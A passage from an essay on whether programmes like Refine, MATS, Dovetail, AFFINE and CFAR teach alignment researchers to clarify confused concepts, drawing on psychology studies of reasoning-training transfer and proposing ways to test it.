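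A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that theory had guided that discovery. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule had to be stable, like a crystal, but without a repeating pattern, so that it could store varied information. James Watson and Francis Crick both credited him. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have collected enormous amounts of data, but the commenter thinks they still understand very little because nobody knows which facts matter. Kwa accepted part of this. He also withdrew his claim that enough data would have made relativity easy to discover, after the commenter pointed out how hard it is to form new concepts. He now thinks that young sciences gain most from deconfusion and mature ones from experiments, but he isn't sure which group AI belongs in.

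The commenter makes a good case that somebody needs to clarify the concepts, but this doesn't show whether a junior researcher can learn to do it in a year.

The comments also include a small example of successful deconfusion. Rockets that burn hydrogen carry more of it than their oxygen can burn. This releases less energy per kilogram of propellant, yet the exhaust comes out faster, which seems impossible. Another commenter looked up the figures and found that the extra hydrogen reduces the energy released by only about 10%. Without it, the flame is so hot that some of the water it produces breaks apart again, which wastes energy. Someone from a university rocketry group added that nozzles also turn a light gas's heat into motion slightly more efficiently. One reply called the explanation impressive deconfusion and asked for a log of the thinking behind it. The commenter had two conflicting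 intuitions, as Soares's method requires, but could also check each idea against published measurements, while Soares's team had nothing comparable for agency.

### Refine

Adam Shimi tried to produce independent researchers more directly. From August to October 2022, he ran Refine, an incubator hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture. He wanted to create conceptual researchers whose agendas differed radically from existing ones, so he planned to teach participants very little and give them a lot of feedback on their own ideas.

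In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi counts zero successes out of five participants by the original standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a direction, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

The participants still benefited from the programme. They published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Other researchers were less complimentary, and some participants had already been working in alignment before the programme. All five said they would highly recommend it.

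Shimi blames how he selected and taught the participants. He had advertised mainly to communities that already talked about alignment, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits he considers essential, such as generating their own ideas and tolerating the difficulties of working alone, but each needed to improve on at least one. He had also spent much of the time discussing his own theories and commenting on ideas. He would now begin with an overview of existing research, explicit exercises and an early effort to challenge everyone's understanding of the problem, because a mentor can give much better feedback to someone who already understands the problem well.

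Five people over three months can't show that this kind of training fails, and the target was extremely ambitious. Few doctoral programmes could get every student to found a new school of thought in the first term. But Shimi set a standard in advance and reported that he had missed it, which makes Refine more informative than programmes that report only participants' satisfaction.

### What MATS can and can't show

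Shimi decided not to run a second cohort, partly because MATS was already training conceptual researchers well. MATS matched each mentee with a mentor, whereas Refine's participants had none of their own. When a reader asked whether anyone had statistics on how many conceptual researchers such programmes produce, Shimi knew of none.

By the end of 2025, MATS had trained more than 450 people. It reported that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 were working directly on AI safety or security, and participants rated the program 9.4 out of 10. These figures cover all its streams, many of which involve experiments on language models, so they don't show how the theory mentees did. MATS also chooses promising applicants who already want to work on AI safety, and many would probably have found such jobs anyway.

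Individual careers are no better as evidence, because the people who continued are easier to find. Lucassen and Larsen went from MATS to Soares's team, and Alex Altair, a MATS scholar and former MIRI fellow, now leads a theory group. Someone who spent a summer on agent foundations, learned little and returned to software engineering is unlikely to have written about it. A place on a theory project isn't proof of skill either. Kwa thought the members of his team, many of whom had come through MATS, were too inexperienced for the work.

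### Dovetail's two fellowships

Altair's group, Dovetail, ran its first fellowship in 2024 and 2025, and its second the following winter. Comparing them is useful because Altair led both and changed several things in between.

Dovetail's report on the first fellowship describes four fellows who together did about 1,000 hours of paid work. After three months they had written four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair had seen the same thing in an earlier project he led, where people spent most of three months learning the background. He let each fellow choose a project, so they had little reason to collaborate and he struggled to follow all four. He also says he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research. A mentor in that position can teach mathematics and good habits, but has little experience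 turning a vague question into a finished theorem.

For its next fellowship, Dovetail offered ten weeks of work, which some fellows could extend to a year. Alfred Harwood, one of the first fellows, helped lead it. The group planned to meet two to five times a week, and everyone had to write something up at the end. The advertisement also listed specific problems, including one about a 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its surroundings. The theorem requires the agent to handle an implausibly large set of goals, so Dovetail asked for a more plausible set.

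Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025 and had a paper by early February. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) builds on a way to learn what an agent knows from the choices it makes. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when it pushes, and we don't. We ask it to either press a green button and then get the door to open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or press a red button and then get it to open more than 50 times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. We ask again with other numbers in place of 50. If the robot switches from red to green at about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every action and situation gives us a map of the robot's world without inspecting its internals.

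The original proof assumed that the robot sees everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. We can still question a robot that chooses randomly, if it is good enough, by looking at which button it prefers. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, each combining only two alternatives, which answers the question in the advertisement.

The first fellows produced a paper too. Harwood and José Faustino wrote *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) with Altair, about a year after their fellowship. That timing fits Altair's impression that useful progress in this field usually takes longer than three months. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which proves related theorems, cites the paper under an earlier title.

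Several things besides the list of problems and the frequent meetings could explain the faster result. By then Dovetail had more money, two leaders, and a new theorem from Richens and colleagues to extend. Cifuentes may also already have been an unusually strong mathematician. The paper isn't typical of what fellows produced in three months, since others in the same cohort mostly gave talks on work in progress or on existing theory.

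It is also unclear how much of this was deconfusion. Richens and colleagues had already defined an agent, a goal and a world model, and by Shimi's definition, proving a stronger theorem about these is ordinary problem solving. Deciding which assumptions a result doesn't need is closer to deconfusion. Cifuentes has said he would also like to find a more general definition of a world model, which would test the skill more directly.

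### A month without output

The AFFINE seminar took almost the opposite approach to Dovetail. Its organizers brought thirty people to a Czech chateau from late April to late May 2026 and asked them not to produce anything. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, programmes that demand results within months push newcomers to accept someone else's framing of the problem. The organizers also expect AI models to improve faster at well-specified problems than at finding the right questions, so they think people should practice the latter.

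The participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, so they tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organizers told them to stop trying to produce impressive work. The organizers say the solution was to state the goal plainly. This is worth copying, because Soares's team had spent about nine months without understanding its mentor's goal.

AFFINE had mentors, including Abram Demski, but participants learned mostly from one another. An app let them list topics they could explain, and others could book a session. Two newcomers can easily share a confusion without noticing, though, and the organizers now want to give each participant a mentor. They also plan to introduce the hard problems earlier and hold workshops on Builder/Breaker.

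A month later, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 and rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organizers warn against taking such numbers seriously and admit that they can't measure whether people learned to think more freely. They are right to be careful, because everyone recommended the Refine programme highly even though nobody met its target.

Other recent programmes include theory in a broader course or fellowship. In April 2026, Iliad began running a month-long course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Agent foundations is one of about twenty topics, and the exercises come with solutions, which gives students the feedback that Soares's team lacked. Iliad's three-month fellowship then offers mentored research. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, pairs researchers from other fields with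 a mentor. Its current fellowship in Cape Town runs until February 2027. The organisation reports where its alumni work, but as with MATS, this doesn't show whether they got better at clarifying concepts.

### Who finds the problem

In these cases, people who received a definite problem were more likely to finish something. But a theorem is easier to see than an improvement in someone's thinking. If we count papers, a mentee who spends three months proving a result about someone else's definition will look better than one who learns to recognize that the definition is wrong.

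Kwa and Gillen were arguing about the same difficulty. When a mentor supplies the problem, mentees get feedback but don't practice finding problems, which is what they most need to practice. But they may spend a year failing if left to find one themselves, as Kwa felt he had. A mentor could make this easier by asking for several small, concrete problems each week and criticizing them before anyone spends a month on one. Mentees would still find their own problems, but they would get the kind of feedback Gillen valued and lose days rather than months to a bad choice.

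Dovetail already has part of a test for this skill. It pays shortlisted applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours turning an idea into a detailed research proposal. If it asked fellows to do the same with an unfamiliar idea at the end of the fellowship, outside experts could compare the two proposals the same way they would compare early and late transcripts. Applicants it narrowly rejected could also write a second proposal and serve as a rough comparison group.

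## Whether reasoning training carries over to new problems

None of the alignment programmes tested whether people got better at clarifying concepts. Psychologists have tested many other kinds of reasoning training, from short lessons in statistics to years of chess. Their results can help a mentor judge whether exercises about thermostats will help a mentee with a confusion that no exercise covers.

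Researchers disagree about how often such transfer happens. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some think it is very hard to find, some think it is everywhere, and some think the concept is unworkable. Part of the reason is that studies often don't define transfer, as Dinsmore et al. (2014) point out, so their results are hard to compare.

### How new a problem can be

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, list nine ways in which a test can differ from the training. Six concern the setting: the subject matter, the place, the time since training, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone, and whether they write, speak or tick boxes. The other three concern what people learned: whether it is a narrow procedure or a general principle, whether researchers measure speed, accuracy or the approach people take, and whether people have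 to remember the method for themselves or only carry it out when told to. Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because that would average results from tests that differ from the training by very different amounts.

When a mentee who has practised replacing "goal" with a description does the same with "agent" the next day, only the word has changed. A year later, the mentee may be writing alone about whether a company can be honest, and will have to remember the method and notice that "honest" is causing confusion.

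### Gumballs and slot machines

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample usually resembles the whole population more closely than a small one does. The 347 participants were adults and high school students. Some read about the law and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. Others read three worked examples. Another group did both, which took about 25 minutes.

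Everyone then answered questions about everyday situations. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Someone who answers well points out that Keith has seen far fewer games than the old man.

People without training used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers. The figure was about 55% for those who had learned only the rule or only the examples, and 64% for those who had learned both. When trained people used statistical reasoning, they also used it correctly more often. The worked examples all concerned things that people can measure, such as sports results, but they helped just as much on problems about slot machines and about choosing a college after one visit.

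The subject matter was therefore new, but the test was otherwise close to the training. People took it immediately after the lesson, and trained participants were told in the instructions that the law might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues warn that the law was probably still fresh in people's minds.

Another of their experiments suggests that people often know an idea but don't notice that it applies. A businesswoman returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent, and is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students who had never taken statistics suggested that she might have been lucky the first time. In another version, a businessman in Japan can't read the menu, so he chooses by dropping a pencil on it. This time 50% of such students mentioned chance. The pencil reminded them of an idea they already had, but a mentee who is confused about agency seldom gets such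 an obvious hint.

To find out what people do without a hint, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men who were taking an introductory statistics course. They called a random half in the first week of term and the others in the last week, and said they were conducting a campus survey about sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year, partly through luck, so his next year is likely to be closer to his average. Many people suggest instead that he stops trying.

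At the start of the course 16% of students gave a statistical answer, and at the end 37% did. On a similar question about batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%. Answers to two other questions didn't improve, and the researchers couldn't explain why. These results are much better evidence of transfer than the laboratory test, because the students were at home, didn't know that the call was connected to the course, and had to think of the law themselves. Still, nearly two thirds of the students near the end of the course didn't apply it to the rookie question. The researchers also chose questions that some untrained people already answer well, and they say short training may not help with harder ones.

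Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett examined much longer training in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*. They compared graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry on everyday problems that required statistics, attention to confounded causes, or conditional logic (reasoning about "if" and "only if"). Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning and reasoning about causes. Law students improved at conditional logic, while chemistry students improved at none of the three. The students seem to have carried over the kind of reasoning they had practised, rather than becoming better thinkers in general. Psychologists and doctors constantly draw conclusions from unreliable evidence about people, whereas chemists can usually control an experiment well enough to avoid the problem.

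### A single lesson against bias

Training can also target a particular mistake. People with confirmation bias look for evidence that fits what they already believe and neglect evidence that could show they are wrong. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game or watch a video about this and other biases. The game, which gave players feedback on their own decisions, reduced each group of biases by at least 32% straight away and by at least 24% two months or more later. For the video, both figures were about 19%. People also improved on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered. But they were still taking a test of bias from researchers who had taught them about bias.

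In *Debiasing training transfers to improve decision making in the field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed that clue. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Some students happened to be scheduled for training before an unannounced business case, and others after it. In the case, a motor racing team must decide whether to race despite the risk of engine failure.

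The researchers modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before that launch, engineers discussed earlier flights on which the rubber seals had been damaged. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. But every flight without damage had taken place in fairly warm weather, and anyone who included those flights would have seen that cold was dangerous. Solving this sort of problem requires people to look for evidence they haven't been given, which makes it more like research than most tests of bias are.

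Trained students were less likely to choose to race, the worse option, though it is unclear by how much. The journal's abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives the reduction as 19%, which is the safer figure to use. Bownds (2019), in *Training to reduce cognitive biases*, quotes an abstract that gives 29%. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the effect was as strong 43 days or more after training as it was after 11 days.

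The training may also have merely made students more cautious, which would have produced the same result because the right answer was not to race. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but so would anyone who had decided against it for some other reason. A second case in which the bold option was correct would help distinguish better reasoning from caution.

### Forecasts and argument maps

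The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested training on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. In a tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events over several years. The project randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training, which included advice to check how often similar events had happened. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of four years. If an untrained forecaster had an average squared error of 0.20, a trained one would have had an error of about 0.18 to 0.19.

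That is a small gain, but it came from very little training and lasted for months on questions the lesson hadn't mentioned. But the forecasters knew they were in a tournament, so they had a constant reminder to use what they had learned.

The organizers also did part of the work that deconfusion researchers have to do themselves, by making vague questions precise before giving them to the forecasters. "Is this government unstable?" has no definite answer, so someone has to turn it into a question like "Will the president leave office before 1 June?" They then have to check that the new question still captures the original worry, since a president can also leave by retiring peacefully.

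Argument mapping is closer to conceptual research. Students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion at the top and each reason linked to the claim it supports. Suppose someone argues that a company can't be blamed for anything because it has no mind. The map needs another box for the unstated premise, "Only things with minds can be blamed", and students can then ask whether that premise is true.

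In 2018, Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a 12-week seminar in which undergraduates mapped the arguments in passages from philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. The students' scores on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group's. Markers who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also rated their final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than essays from a parallel lecture course.

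These are large effects, and the essays are especially relevant because the students had to produce arguments as well as judge them. But the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, so its students may have been keener to improve. They also got far more feedback than most students do, so the diagrams may not have been what helped. The LSAT does include arguments in which a word changes meaning halfway through, but it lists that flaw among five possible answers, where it is much easier to recognize than in your own draft.

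### Smaller gains in larger reviews

Individual studies can make training look better than it is, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) combined 341 results from experiments on teaching critical thinking and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations on standardized tests. Teaching worked better when it included discussion, realistic problems and mentoring, although the studies varied a great deal.

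Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel (2016) estimated that critical thinking improves by 0.59 standard deviations over a normal college education, but more recent studies found smaller gains than older ones. Courses may not account for all of the gain, since students also get older and read a lot at college. Huber and Kuncel doubted that adding critical thinking to the whole curriculum makes much difference in the long run.

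Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have reviewed studies of training in chess, music and working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. People often hope such training will raise intelligence or school grades, an effect called far transfer. Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019) found that working memory training improves performance on other memory tasks, but that far transfer disappears almost entirely once researchers use active control groups, whose members do some other engaging task, and account for unpublished results.

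I don't think these reviews contradict the results on statistical training. The law of large numbers applies directly to the baseball question, but chess lessons could help with fractions only by improving some general ability, and the evidence that they do is poor. A deconfusion exercise is therefore more likely to transfer if a mentor can say exactly which step it teaches and where else a mentee could use it. "Replace the disputed word with a description" meets this condition. Physics puzzles may meet it if they teach people to check answers they feel sure of, but not if they are meant to make people cleverer in general.

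### CFAR's workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) wanted its training to carry over to participants' whole lives. From 2012 to 2020 it ran workshops lasting about four days, where people learned techniques for things like planning and noticing their own motives, and practised them on their own problems. Co-founder Anna Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that most of its donations in those years came from people concerned about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI.

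CFAR evaluated these workshops in more detail than any alignment programme has evaluated its own training. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared participants' self-reports from shortly before a workshop with their self-reports about a year later. CFAR sent the second survey to 196 people, and 135 completed it.

Participants were somewhat happier (by 0.19 standard deviations), more conscientious (0.24) and more satisfied with their work (0.36). They were also more likely to say that their emotions helped them reach their goals (0.41). The largest improvement (0.45) was in how often they said they used effective approaches to projects, such as anticipating obstacles. Income, hours worked and openness to ideas didn't change significantly.

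Hardly any of this concerns how well people reason. Keys says the study did not focus on participants' "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs. The survey did ask about four reasoning errors, but participants as a whole showed no significant error on three of them, so it could not have detected an improvement on those three.

The remaining question was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. Many people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Anne is married.

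Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. CFAR gave the puzzle to different people each time so that nobody could benefit from having seen it. That left only about 60 people in each group. By my rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26. So the study provides almost no evidence that CFAR improved reasoning, though it doesn't rule out an improvement.

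The larger changes are also hard to interpret because people rated themselves. Keys points out that a workshop can change which answer people think is the good one. Someone who has just spent four days hearing about the value of anticipating obstacles may report doing it more often without having changed. For this reason, he recommends giving less weight to the questions about planning and emotions, which had the two largest effects.

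People who got nothing from the workshop may have been less likely to answer the second survey. If everyone who didn't reply had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69% as large as the measured ones, and the improvement in approaches to projects would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys thinks this is too pessimistic. For two of the workshops, CFAR kept contacting people until 88% had replied, and the average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

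The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Keys argues that people in their twenties don't normally change this much in a year. Conscientiousness, for example, usually rises by about 0.03 standard deviations, an eighth of what he found. If participants had all been improving steadily anyway, those who answered the second survey after 15 months should have improved more than those who answered after six, but they hadn't. These are good arguments against steady improvement, but people who pay for a rationality workshop have probably decided to change their lives, and may also change jobs or start therapy around the same time. A comparison with people who wanted to attend but couldn't would have helped separate these effects from the workshop's.

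*my experience of the 2025 cfar workshop* cites CFAR's study as a reason to attend and compares its result for work satisfaction with the benefit of antidepressants, about 0.3 standard deviations. But the antidepressant figure is the improvement beyond what a placebo produces, while CFAR's figure includes the effects of everything that happened to participants during the year. When a reader objected that the study had no control group, the essay's author, posting as cookie penguin, agreed that this was a flaw.

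CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012. People who attended became more confident in their ability to solve problems and more emotionally stable. Keys is cautious about these results because the trial measured many things in few people, so some differences were likely to appear by chance. CFAR also interviewed people in the trial about intellectual topics and tried to score their reasoning. This was closer to a test of deconfusion than anything in the later survey, but CFAR dropped it because the scoring was unreliable and took a lot of work. A mentor who wants to score conversations about agency would probably have the same difficulty, and might do better with the paired comparisons of transcripts.

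Dan Keys later explained on LessWrong that no definitive measure of rationality exists. CFAR used standard psychological scales as a rough check that its workshops had some effect, but the scales were little help in deciding how to improve the workshops. CFAR also surveyed former participants in 2016 and judged that 18% had moved to a substantially better path for helping the world, with CFAR playing a significant role. Like the career figures from alignment programmes, this figure doesn't measure whether anyone reasons better.

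Salamon herself writes in *Comment reply* that CFAR got less far than she might have hoped in creating an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems such as AI risk. By her account, CFAR kept classes that its staff found convincing and gave too little weight to whether they helped anyone make lasting progress on outside problems. CFAR resumed workshops in November 2025. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* lists what data to collect as one of its unsolved puzzles, and Salamon's account of the November workshop relies on exit surveys and the staff's impressions.

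### Answering a question and finding a better one

Other researchers face a milder form of CFAR's difficulty. Most have tested whether people avoid known mistakes, because that is much easier than testing whether they can improve a question. The table compares what people had to do in each study with what a deconfusion researcher would have to do.

| Training | What researchers measured | What deconfusion would require |
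|---|---|---|
| Law of large numbers (Fong and colleagues) | Explanations of a described event, such as a rookie's worse second season | Noticing that the description depends on an unclear word |
| Graduate study (Lehman and colleagues) | Answers to set problems in statistics, causes and logic | Reasoning where no field has supplied the rules |
| Game or video about bias (Morewedge and colleagues) | How far people showed biases that researchers had already named | Finding mistakes that nobody has named |
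| Bias training before a business case (Sellier and colleagues) | A choice between racing and withdrawing | Asking whether these are the right options |
| Forecasting (Chang and colleagues) | Accuracy on questions with definite answers | Turning a vague worry into such a question |
| Argument mapping (Cullen and colleagues) | Multiple-choice answers about short arguments, and essays | Replacing a concept that the argument relies on |
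| Critical thinking courses and college (Abrami and colleagues; Huber and Kuncel) | Scores on standardized tests | Producing work that has no answer key |
| Chess, music and memory training (Sala and Gobet) | Intelligence, memory and school performance | Clarifying an unfamiliar idea |
| CFAR workshops (Keys) | Participants' reports about their own lives, and a few reasoning puzzles | Showing clearer reasoning to someone else |

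The essays in Cullen's study come closest, because a student could have earned a high mark by finding a better question. But the markers scored the whole essay, so we can't tell how often this happened.

The telephone survey could be adapted to test for it directly. A caller with no visible connection to a mentoring programme would phone a random half of the mentees before the programme started and the other half several months after it ended, and say that the call was about opinions on work. The caller might ask, "People with easy jobs are in a better mood during the day, but people with demanding jobs are more satisfied with their lives. Who is better off?" The caller would record whether the mentee noticed that "better off" could refer to either mood or satisfaction, and whether they suggested a question that someone could answer, such as which job a person would choose again after trying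 both.

The caller should also ask some questions that are already clear, such as the price of a train ticket, because a mentee who has learned only to say "it depends what you mean" will say it about those too. Fong and colleagues similarly included problems with adequate samples, to catch people who had only learned to complain about sample size. On most of these problems, trained people complained no more often than others, but on three of them the rate rose from about 10% to 16%.

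Even this test would require several programmes to combine their mentees over a few years, because Fong and colleagues needed 193 people to detect an increase from 16% to 37% with confidence, and Dovetail's first fellowship had four. The test would show whether people notice an ambiguity in a sentence they have just heard, which is much easier than noticing one in an argument they have spent a year on.
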